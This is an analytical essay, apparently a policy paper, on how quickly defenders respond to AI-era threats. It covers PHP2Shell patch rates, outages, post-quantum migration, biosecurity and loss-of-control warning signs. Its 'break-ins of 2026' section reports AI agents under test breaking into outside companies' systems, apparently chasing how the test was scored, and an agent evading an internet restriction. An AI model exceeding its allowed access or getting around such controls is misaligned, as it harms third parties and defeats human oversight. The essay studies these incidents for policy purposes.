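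PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. Amazon reported that its honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers, had recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the advance notice. Amazon could not say how the attacker had learned about the flaws. This is one company's report, and an attempt against a decoy does not prove that anyone broke into a real server. If the report is right, any response that began with the notice came too late to protect everyone.

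The attack clearly worked. One researcher put $2,000 in bitcoin on a vulnerable website and invited people to steal it, and somebody did so in less than a day. On 26 October, CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaws and gave federal agencies three days to deal with them. How much damage followed is less clear. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said attackers had used PHP2Shell to breach a European government, but later withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they had got in.

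### Who installed the fix

The best data on the response come from IPinfo, a company that scans the internet. It followed 87,865 live websites that were running PHP 8.2 to 8.5 and did not yet show a fixed version on 22 October. Its analysts grouped the sites by network, because the network often determines who installs updates. Managed hosting companies update PHP for their customers, while customers who rent a cloud server have to do it themselves.

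| Sites in the sample | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Five managed hosting networks | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Four cloud providers | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| All other networks | not given | 39.3% |
| All 87,865 sites | not given | 49% |

The managed networks were Host Europe, A2 Hosting, Oderland and two GoDaddy networks. The clouds were Amazon, DigitalOcean, Oracle and Contabo, which all ended between 21% and 24%. That similarity suggests the gap depends more on who runs the updates than on the quality of any one provider.

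This comparison is more useful than most crisis data because every owner faced the same flaw and the same alarming news, and could get the same fix on the same day. Managed hosts finished deploying it within two days. After that, the updated share among cloud owners rose by less than one percentage point a day. At that pace, it would have taken more than six weeks from the fix's release to reach half. Most of the updates IPinfo could see came in the first two days.

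IPinfo left out sites that already showed a fixed version on 22 October, so the 12.5% is a share of only the cloud sites whose owners had not updated on the first day. The share of all cloud sites with the fix must have been higher. IPinfo chose the five managed networks because those companies update PHP for their customers, so they may not represent every host that promises to do so. Across the 395 networks with at least 20 sites in the study, the median share fixed after two weeks was 32%.

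Owners who choose managed hosting may also differ from those who rent a bare server. Many cloud servers had been neglected long before October. Two-thirds were at least four releases out of date, and after two weeks fewer than a fifth of that group had visibly updated. Some owners have to rebuild a packaged copy of their whole application to update it. Others have forgotten that the server exists, so an emergency warning does not prompt them to update it.

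### Old versions and hidden ones

Censys, another company that scans the internet, counted many more PHP services, including those running older versions. At 7:15 a.m. on Monday 26 October, it saw about 32.4 million still running a vulnerable version, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026). About 9.9 million had moved to a fixed version since the release.

Most of the updates came immediately. Owners and hosts updated roughly 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, but only 346,000 in the 24 hours before the Monday count, a fall of more than 90%. The weekend probably explains part of the drop, since 22 and 23 October were a Thursday and a Friday and the low figure covers Sunday. IPinfo's two weeks of data suggest that the pace did not recover much afterward, at least for cloud-hosted services.

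Many owners also had no simple fix to install. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists official fixed releases only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, so only about 8.8 million vulnerable services could switch to a finished release from the same branch. About 24 million of the services that showed their version, nearly three-quarters of the vulnerable ones, were running 8.1 or older. PHP's developers published corrected source code for versions 7.4 to 8.1, which an owner or supplier has to build into a working program, but they published nothing for versions 5.4 to 7.3.

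Owners on old PHP versions have to move to a newer branch to get the fix, which may mean rewriting parts of the website and testing everything that depends on it. IPinfo tracked 265,141 live sites on PHP 5.4 to 8.1, and 2.8% had moved to a fixed version after two weeks. By contrast, Censys found the fix on about 75% of services running 8.5, the newest branch, within five days, and on just under half of those running 8.2 or 8.3. Owners who had kept up with routine updates did not have to fit years of postponed work into a single week.

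These counts probably overstate how many servers were vulnerable, because scanners rely on the version number that a server reports. Many Linux distributions add a fix to the PHP version they already ship without changing its number, so a patched server still looks vulnerable. Some hosting companies do the same, and GoDaddy says it patched every PHP version that way. The figures also run a few days behind, because a scanner detects an update only on its next visit. Censys removed about 850,000 services that reported version numbers PHP never released, since those services were probably decoys.

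IPinfo tried to limit the error from unseen patches by excluding sites whose version carried a Linux distribution's tag. Only 2% of the cloud sites ran the standard version from Ubuntu, a common distribution, and the Red Hat family and Amazon's own Linux gave their fixes new version numbers. Unseen patches could therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 96% and 23%. Censys' worldwide total is much less certain.

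A larger gap in Censys' data is that 58.4 million of the roughly 102 million PHP services it found, or 57%, did not show their version. About 11 million were visibly fixed. The share fixed by 26 October was therefore between 11%, if none of the services with hidden versions were fixed, and 68%, if all of them were. It could be higher if many fixes left the version number unchanged. So nobody knows whether most of the world's PHP servers had the defense after five days, even though this was one of the most closely watched patches of the year.

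### Deadlines and attacks

IPinfo also looked at what got owners to act in other emergencies that autumn. In October, after some secret keys issued under a root certificate leaked, Google said its Chrome browser would stop trusting that certificate from 27 October. A certificate proves to a browser that a website is genuine, and many other certificates depend on a root certificate. On 21 October, 568 of the 643 American university web addresses that IPinfo checked still depended on that root. A week later, 57 did. Google could force this change because Chrome would have rejected the site of any university that missed the date. Like the year-2000 problem, the change had a fixed date, but Google chose this one, about six days ahead.

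Attacks also prompted owners to defend their equipment, though more crudely, by disconnecting it from the internet rather than updating it. On 11 and 12 October, attackers tampered with the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets. The number of control panels for Danfoss refrigeration equipment that IPinfo could reach in France fell from 1,324 before the attacks to 131 about a month later. After researchers published six new flaws in newer Danfoss controllers on 11 November, the French count fell only from 131 to 125.

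Two flaws in the Java and Ruby languages were published in mid-November, with no deadline or prominent attack to prompt a response. In two weeks, the number of exposed servers fell by 4% for Java and by less than 2% for Ruby. These figures are weak evidence of a slow response. They show that few owners disconnected their servers, but they don't show how many installed the fix, because an outsider cannot see which version of Java or Ruby a server runs.

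### The November outages

A hurried patch can also break the system it protects. In about a week up to 18 November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. Hendrix and Faler wrote that the outages suggested rushed patching was breaking systems, but the public explanations support this for only one of the five.

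| Organization | Stated cause | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Patching kept some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage of its internal network | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence |
| FAA | Routers in Texas and Arkansas flooded its systems with data; later, a misconfigured router | FAA; Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in hardware on its own premises, unrelated to a cyberattack | The bank |
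| Microsoft | An earlier upgrade of network capacity, unrelated to cyber or AI | The company |

Clayton said the NSA had been patching a flaw, announced in October, that people had found with heavy help from AI. Mother Jones reports that he and others in the administration also suspected the other outages had a common cause. Senator Mark Warner blamed pressure to patch many flaws at once on systems that "weren't built to handle that pace of change."

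On the available evidence, only one outage should be counted as linked to patching, and it happened at an agency with far more security expertise than most of those that need to patch. Nobody has published evidence that contradicts the companies' statements or the account Duffy gave under questioning in the Senate on 2 December, and large organizations also have outages in ordinary weeks. Haste could still have played a part in the outages attributed to a router mistake and a capacity upgrade, since engineers who are busy with patches may check other changes less carefully. Companies also have reasons to prefer a dull explanation.

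That one case shows that owners have a reason to wait besides laziness. Patching on the first day can break a working system, but waiting leaves it exposed to attacks that the release of the fix makes easier. Unlike a managed host, the owner of a single server cannot test the patch on a few spare machines first.

The outages may also have received more political attention than their causes justified. Moira Bergin, a Democratic staff director on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, said people had slept in airports for a weekend and that members of Congress felt pressure to respond "whatever the cause," according to MeriTalk. She expected the incoming Democratic majority to try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and hire security staff faster. She said the money had been missing because politicians prefer to spend on things voters can see, and a secure network isn't visible.

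### Post-quantum encryption

The owner of an up-to-date system could patch PHP in minutes, but replacing encryption takes years. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on math problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses problems that should be hard even for such a computer.

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement on the NSA's website that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use," but that these were not "an immediate and widespread threat." The NSA (2026) was more urgent in its own release the same day, telling owners of national security systems, which carry military and intelligence information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

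Early reports disagreed about what prompted the warning. Two days before it, Anthropic had published theoretical papers on lattices, the kind of math behind the new post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's push to those papers. But a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times). On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (Inquisitr, 2026). These private disclosures are therefore the more likely trigger.

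The published papers, if anything, give reason for caution about the new standards. Anthropic's main result attacks the math behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than older methods only when keys are far longer than anyone uses. At real key lengths it is much slower than existing attacks. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company still called ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest algorithms available, but said the work lowered its long-term confidence in them. A sensible response, which the NSA also asked for, is to build systems in which engineers can swap one algorithm for another.

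Outsiders, including the funders and officials who have to act, cannot judge how serious the private findings are and must rely on the word of the few people who know the details. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal," according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

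The government had started well before this warning. In 2022, the NSA planned to finish moving national security systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2035 (Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). The Pentagon ordered its departments to list all the cryptography they used and to name people to lead the change (Collins, *Pentagon Orders Components to Maintain Cryptography Inventory, Designate PQC Migration Leads*, 2025). In June 2026, an executive order from President Trump moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and the NSA announced measures to carry it out around the end of September. A rule requiring new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms was already due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

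If both deadlines fall at the end of the year, the June order roughly halved the remaining time, from about nine and a half years to four and a half. That shortens the official timeline, but not necessarily the time the work will take. Trump signed the order months before the December warning. In its December release, the NSA urged more speed but did not set a new date.

Many devices use an algorithm built into their hardware to check that their basic software is genuine, and the NSA warns that some of these are difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If the algorithm can't be updated, the owner has to replace the device. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so if an organization finishes upgrading its encryption in 2030, its messages from 2026 will still be exposed.

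Organizations that control their own systems set much earlier dates. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and Google in 2029. The day after the warning, Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used older cryptographic method, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors, says post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

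British officials were more cautious. The National Cyber Security Centre's timeline asks large organizations to have a plan by 2028 for moving to post-quantum cryptography and to finish the move by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. After the American warning, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and advised a "measured approach" for most others. The November outages give his caution some support, since a rushed change to encryption can lock people out of working systems.

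### One operator acting for many

Premise 3 holds for part of cyber defense. In the cases with good data, owners moved fast when one organization could do the work for thousands of them, as the hosting companies did, or could impose consequences for delay, as Google did with the certificate. Otherwise, owners who were ready patched PHP2Shell in a two-day burst and the rest followed slowly, though the threat was equally visible to both groups.

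The managed hosts' speed may owe more to earlier work than to crisis mobilization. Before October, they had already built systems that update thousands of customers at once, and they might have installed a less famous fix almost as quickly. IPinfo has no comparable figures for a routine patch, so nobody can calculate a compression factor for PHP2Shell. The emergency probably did speed up the cloud owners who patched in the first two days.

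When one operator acts for many organizations, its mistakes can affect all of them, as happened with the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024. Some systems are also hard for an outside operator to take over. A hosting company can update a standard copy of PHP because it is nearly the same on every site, but it cannot rewrite a customer's old web application, let alone a water utility's control system.

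Internet scans also miss the machines that matter most here, such as those that hold hospital records or control pumps, because these machines usually are, or should be, behind a firewall. Hospitals and utilities have at least as many reasons to delay patching as someone renting a cloud server, and an outage would hurt them more. On their own, they would therefore probably patch a smaller share of their systems in two weeks than the 23% of cloud sites fixed in that time.

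## AI threats that may give no clear sign before serious harm

In the cyber cases of 2026, defenders had some notice because Anthropic showed what Mythos could do before most attackers had anything like it. Premise 4 is that other AI threats will also become visible early enough for a faster deployment to help. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect the next threats to be harder to defend against. They think a few weeks' notice might have been enough for companies that used Mythos to fix their own software, but vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare.

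| Threat | Likely first clear sign | Warning time | Deployment time of the main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | An outbreak | About three months, if nobody acts on earlier tests | Two months for more respirators from spare lines; about nine months for a very fast vaccine; three years for new factories |
| Loss of control of AI systems | AI agents breaking into outside systems, July 2026 | Unknown | Weeks for a company to pause; probably a year or more for binding law; unknown for reliable methods of control |
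| Gradual harms | Perhaps none | Years or decades | Years, once somebody decides to act |

These estimates are rough. They rest mostly on Covid-19, factory construction and the events of 2026.

### An outbreak as the first sign

If someone used AI to make a dangerous pathogen, the first clear sign might be sick people. In the Covid-19 pandemic, 87 days passed between the first report from a hospital in Hubei and Britain's first lockdown. A deliberately caused epidemic might leave less time to respond.

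Few defenses could arrive within three months. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants a vaccine for the next new disease in 100 days, compared with 326 for Covid-19, according to aghuff in *The Defender's Advantage*. Once that vaccine was ready, the United States needed another 162 days to vaccinate half its adults. At that pace, even a vaccine developed in 100 days would take 262 days, or almost nine months, to reach half of adults. The newsletter adds that a fast vaccine helps much less against a virus that keeps changing its surface.

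Respirators can be ready sooner, in about two months, but only from spare production lines like 3M's. A company building on an empty site might need three years to reach full output. Indoor air filters are already on sale, but the standard for using them in an outbreak is still voluntary. In the first three months, then, people would mostly depend on stockpiles, spare production lines and staying apart.

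The origin of the outbreak could also be in dispute, as scientists and governments still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. The dispute would matter much more for decisions about AI than for vaccines, which work the same way whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory. If nobody can show that the pathogen was engineered, or that a model helped, officials have weak grounds for restricting models or screening DNA orders more strictly, and the attacker could strike again. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, thinks tools that trace a pathogen to its source clearly favor defenders, because they deter attackers and don't help anyone make a weapon.

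Failed attacks might give an earlier warning, if anyone noticed them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed several times in the 1990s to use botulinum and anthrax as weapons. When it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, neighbors complained about the smell, but investigators did not establish what had happened until years later.

### Why attackers have the edge in biology

RAND, an American research organization, published a study in 2025 that identified five differences between attack and defense in biology. Four of them favor the attacker, according to Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*:

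- **Speed.** A pathogen multiplies by itself, while people have to make and distribute every dose of a vaccine.
- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and defending against it costs billions.
- **Choice.** An attacker needs one pathogen, and defenders face more than 1,500 known to infect humans, plus any engineered versions.
- **Failure.** An attacker can try again after failing, but a single success could cause a pandemic.

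The fifth difference favors defenders, who have more money and equipment and can work in the open.

The cost difference is a smaller problem because governments can afford billions, and Covid-19 vaccines were worth far more than they cost. Respirators and clean air also reduce the attacker's advantage in choosing a pathogen, since they work against nearly anything airborne. Speed is the hardest of the attacker's four advantages to overcome, because a defense that people start building after the outbreak has to catch up with exponential growth.

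Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, argue that governments can't reliably block AI tools that design proteins, because nobody can tell from a new protein's sequence alone whether it is dangerous. They want the United States instead to be able to design a treatment in days and manufacture it in weeks. Their proposal is close to the strong reading of the mobilization argument, but it depends on factories, data and approval rules that the government would have to set up beforehand. They note that in 2025 the country had no standing federal capacity to make computer-designed antibodies in large volumes at short notice. They also think AI helps attackers more than defenders, because a treatment has to be safe as well as effective, and the data needed to design one are scattered or private.

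All of this describes what an attacker could do, but actual attacks have been very rare. A workshop report from a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CGSR (2026), says there is no good explanation for this near-total absence, since the technical barriers seem low. With so few cases, nobody can calculate how likely an attack is or how much warning it would give.

### Tests of models as an early warning

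A test can show that a model would help an attacker before anyone uses it in an attack. If officials treated such a result as the first clear sign, they could have years of warning instead of months.

AI companies have been giving this kind of warning for some time. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* collects several from 2025. In February, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In April, researchers reported that its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In one trial at Anthropic, a participant using Claude scored 91%, though the average score was below 80%. Anthropic would consider the risk substantially higher at 80%.

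No AI-enabled mass attack had become public by early December 2026, 22 months after OpenAI's first warning. Those 22 months would have been enough time to add respirator production lines and stockpile masks, but not to bring a new factory to full output. In response to the tests, OpenAI tightened the biological safeguards on a new product, and Anthropic moved to a stricter level of security. Both measures restricted models, which a company can do on its own. The US government recognized the risk in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, but the administration had also proposed budget cuts at the two federal bodies that do much of the testing.

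Officials who wanted to wait could point to the best experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half the participants could use the internet without AI, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

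| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (main result) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

In the main result, AI did not help beginners finish the laboratory work, even though the models included o3, which had beaten 94% of virologists on a written test. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

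The study is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people in either group finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

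A real attack would be harder than the tasks, which left out steps such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory. But the models are now old, and a patient attacker could learn to use them better than people who had four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. It is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not give most beginners the skills of a virologist, but little evidence about models from late 2026 or people who already have some training.

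The trial was also slow to produce results, which came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after it started on 26 June 2025. Open-weight models have typically lagged the frontier by about eight months, so if this trial had found a large effect, the warning would have come at about the time anyone could download a comparable model. Shorter tests give quicker but less convincing results. When the GAO covertly tested four popular chatbots, it got them to help plan attacks within 12 hours, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, planned hearings. OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models were safer.

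That reply can be made after almost any test, because the model will usually have changed by the time the results appear. Experts also disagree about what the results mean. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says AI shortens the time needed to develop biological capabilities that once took years of specialized expertise. This is hard to reconcile with the trial unless the newer models are much better or AI mainly helps people with some training.

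A test can sometimes lead a government to act quickly, as happened with Mythos. Companies with early access warned officials that the model could undermine critical infrastructure, and the June executive order followed within about two months. The government's quick response was again to restrict access. Less than two weeks after the order, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

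Cyber test results are also easier to believe than biological ones, because anyone with the software can check that a flaw is real, while nobody can safely check a biological threat by carrying it out. A company that discovers a dangerous ability may hesitate to report it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that after the Mythos ban, an executive with a dangerous biological result might be reluctant to tell the administration.

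### The fire-alarm debate

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop them. One side of the debate about whether this danger will become obvious in time goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people.

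Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to the fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without embarrassment.

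In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no event will do for AGI what a fire alarm does for a fire, which is to make the danger common knowledge and make it socially acceptable to act. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with today's tools. And each time a computer passes a famous milestone, people can say that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

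Others expect weaker AI systems to fail visibly before stronger ones become dangerous. In a 2023 essay, Barnett rejected the idea that society will notice the danger too late. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that a disaster such as a simple AI attacking a nuclear power station could change public attitudes at once. Such a disaster would be a *warning shot*, a limited harmful event that shows a larger danger before it arrives. The same reader thought a global catastrophe might come without one. Another reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools hold fire drills, so a society could agree on a signal and practice its response.

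Yudkowsky and the people who expect accidents are partly talking about different things. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot, and a widely agreed milestone of ability as a typical fire alarm. Yudkowsky could be right that no milestone will settle how close AGI is, and accidents could still come first. The accidents matter more for the mobilization argument. For an accident to prompt mobilization, it has to happen early enough, and people have to notice it and see it as a sign of something larger.

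### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

Soon after the OpenAI hacking incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would also require AI companies to report such incidents.

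| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 4 |
| 23 July | House members have unveiled the "kill switch" bill | 7 |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | 33 |
| 10 September | OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety rules | 56 |
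| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes a call to slow the pace of development | 58 |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | 75 |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI agents | 76 |
| 4 December | Federal bills are circulating without a consensus | 141 |

Axios reported the August pause. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September it announced a second, broader pause after an agent in a training run got around an internet restriction, according to the Press Trust of India.

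Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the rules OpenAI requested included independent assessments and evaluations before a model's release. The accord calls for internal and external auditors but is not binding. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that researchers and lawyers at the Senate hearing discussed who should be liable for what agents do and how to protect government systems.

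Companies therefore acted within about a month, the White House got voluntary promises in two and a half, and after four and a half months Congress had passed no binding law in response. This is not unusually slow, since Congress took more than a year to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill. There is also political pressure to act. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to assess future AI incidents and advise Congress on them, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But Democrats will control Congress while Trump, who prefers "self-policing," remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New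 Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The break-ins support the people who expected visible failures first, because AI systems acted without their developers' authorization, the public heard about it, and powerful people reacted. Yudkowsky's fear that people would keep quiet to avoid looking foolish fits 2026 poorly, when a senator could call AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. But he also wrote that even if alarm became socially acceptable near the end, experts would still disagree about what the signs meant.

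People can easily disagree about these incidents. The agents were in hacking tests when they broke out, so a skeptic can treat the break-ins as badly run experiments instead of a preview of AI that escapes control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That would reassure some people and alarm others, because nobody had told the agents to do this.

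In Anthropic's case, the earliest break-in happened in April but did not become public until the end of July. Even a visible failure gives no warning until someone finds it. Later failures may be harder to find, because systems that are good at hacking could also be better at avoiding detection. Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing policy, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If developers fix only the misbehavior they can see, incidents could become rarer while the danger grows.

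Nobody knows whether a loss of control that causes serious harm will follow these break-ins, or how soon. How long a defense takes depends on its type. A few companies can pause training or restrict an agent's internet access within days or weeks. Inspections and mandatory reporting need laws and trained staff. Making very capable systems reliably do what people intend is an unsolved research problem, like developing an HIV vaccine, so emergency money can't guarantee a solution by a certain date.

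### Harms without an event

Some harms from AI could build up without any incident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and government as organizations replace human work and judgment with AI. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Companies and agencies adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and institutions that no longer need people's work have less reason to serve them.

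Such a process may never lead to mobilization, because it would be slow and Birkland's focusing events are sudden. Each step would also have an ordinary explanation, such as lower costs, and the officials who would have to declare an emergency might be among those who benefit from the process. The closest precedent in this respect is smoking, where effective measures came decades after the harm was widely understood.

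Delay also makes the defense slower to deploy. An agency that has relied on AI for one year can rehire its former staff, but after fifteen years it would have to train new people, perhaps without anyone who remembers how to do the job. In the other cases, the deployment time stayed roughly the same while officials hesitated, but here it grows, so a long warning time is less useful than it seems.

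Slow harms can still become political issues without a disaster. In the November 2026 elections, 56% of people in one exit poll said AI and data centers had played a large part in how they voted for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures against data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. But people can see a data center and blame it for their electricity bills, so it is easier to organize a vote against one than against a gradual loss of influence.

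### The evidence dilemma and false alarms

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the underlying problem an *evidence dilemma*. Because AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly, policymakers often have to make decisions before they have much scientific evidence. Early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to a risk that arrives too fast to manage. As an example of how fast a risk can arrive, the report cited students' use of AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

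Waiting for clear evidence and then acting fast, as the mobilization argument allows, avoids the dilemma only if the defense can still arrive in time after the evidence appears, which it mostly can't in an outbreak.

Acting early risks a false alarm, which can make people ignore the next one. In 1976, the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some developed a paralyzing nerve disorder. The Mythos ban, which lasted only weeks, could weaken the next restriction in the same way. Leicht and Phillips-Robins cite it as overreach, and Anthropic said the weakness that prompted it was common in models anyone could already download.

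Responding to a false alarm can still be the right decision. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost. With a one-in-ten chance and a preventable loss of $100 billion, a response that costs less than $10 billion is justified, even though nine out of ten such responses will look wasteful afterward.

Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm when there was actually a fire. He left anyway, because it took only a few minutes and everyone else was leaving too. One of his readers said he normally ignores fire alarms. People will put up with many false alarms that only make them walk to the parking lot, but probably very few that shut down a service thousands of companies use.

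## What to prepare before a crisis, and what restrictions are then worth

In the fast cases, people had done much of the slowest work before the emergency began. Governments therefore have to prepare some defenses without knowing which threat will come. They also have to decide how long to restrict dangerous AI capabilities while people build the remaining defenses.

### Three positions

The best argument for waiting to mobilize until a threat appears is that early money often goes to the wrong defense. Much of the spending to fix the year-2000 bug in embedded chips was probably unnecessary. Tools also improve, so a government that built vaccine factories in 2010 would probably have equipped them for older methods than mRNA. A crisis also brings money and relaxed rules that legislators rarely grant in calm times. Waiting makes sense for a defense whose slow steps are already finished, such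 as a vaccine on a proven platform, but not for one that needs a new factory.

**Temporary restrictions give defenders time.** Toner, like Ee and Kraprayoon, wants defenders to use the adaptation buffer to prepare. CSIS asks every business that uses large software systems to strengthen its defenses within a few months. Restrictions have drawbacks even when they work. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that they delay useful products, make it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims, and separate organizations that have access from those that don't.

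Restrictions need to be stronger where defenses can't be hurried. Nobody knows when reliable methods for controlling very capable AI will exist, and if a defense might take ten years, a delay of a few months doesn't help much. Sherwood-Randall and McQuade (2026) apply this thinking to biology in *Deterrence by Resilience*. They want binding federal rules for AI models above set levels of computing power and biological ability, with safety tests before release and compulsory incident reports. They would also make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. That rule still works after a model leaks, because an attacker has to get the DNA from somewhere.

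Sherwood-Randall and McQuade want preparation as well as rules. The main objection to relying on restrictions alone comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that a single barrier eventually fails. Restrictions can also slow defenders. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes AI tools that already help scientists design vaccines and track diseases.

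### When a few months of delay matter

A few months of delay matter only if they let a defense arrive before serious harm. Suppose the first clear sign is a test showing that a new model has a dangerous ability. Officials take two months to act, as they did after Mythos. Without restrictions, attackers cause serious harm four months after the test, though that figure is only an assumption. Restrictions delay the harm by eight months, roughly how far open-weight models trail the frontier, so it comes twelve months after the test.

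| Defense | Deployment time | Ready, in months after the test | Eight months of restrictions are |
|---|---|---|---|
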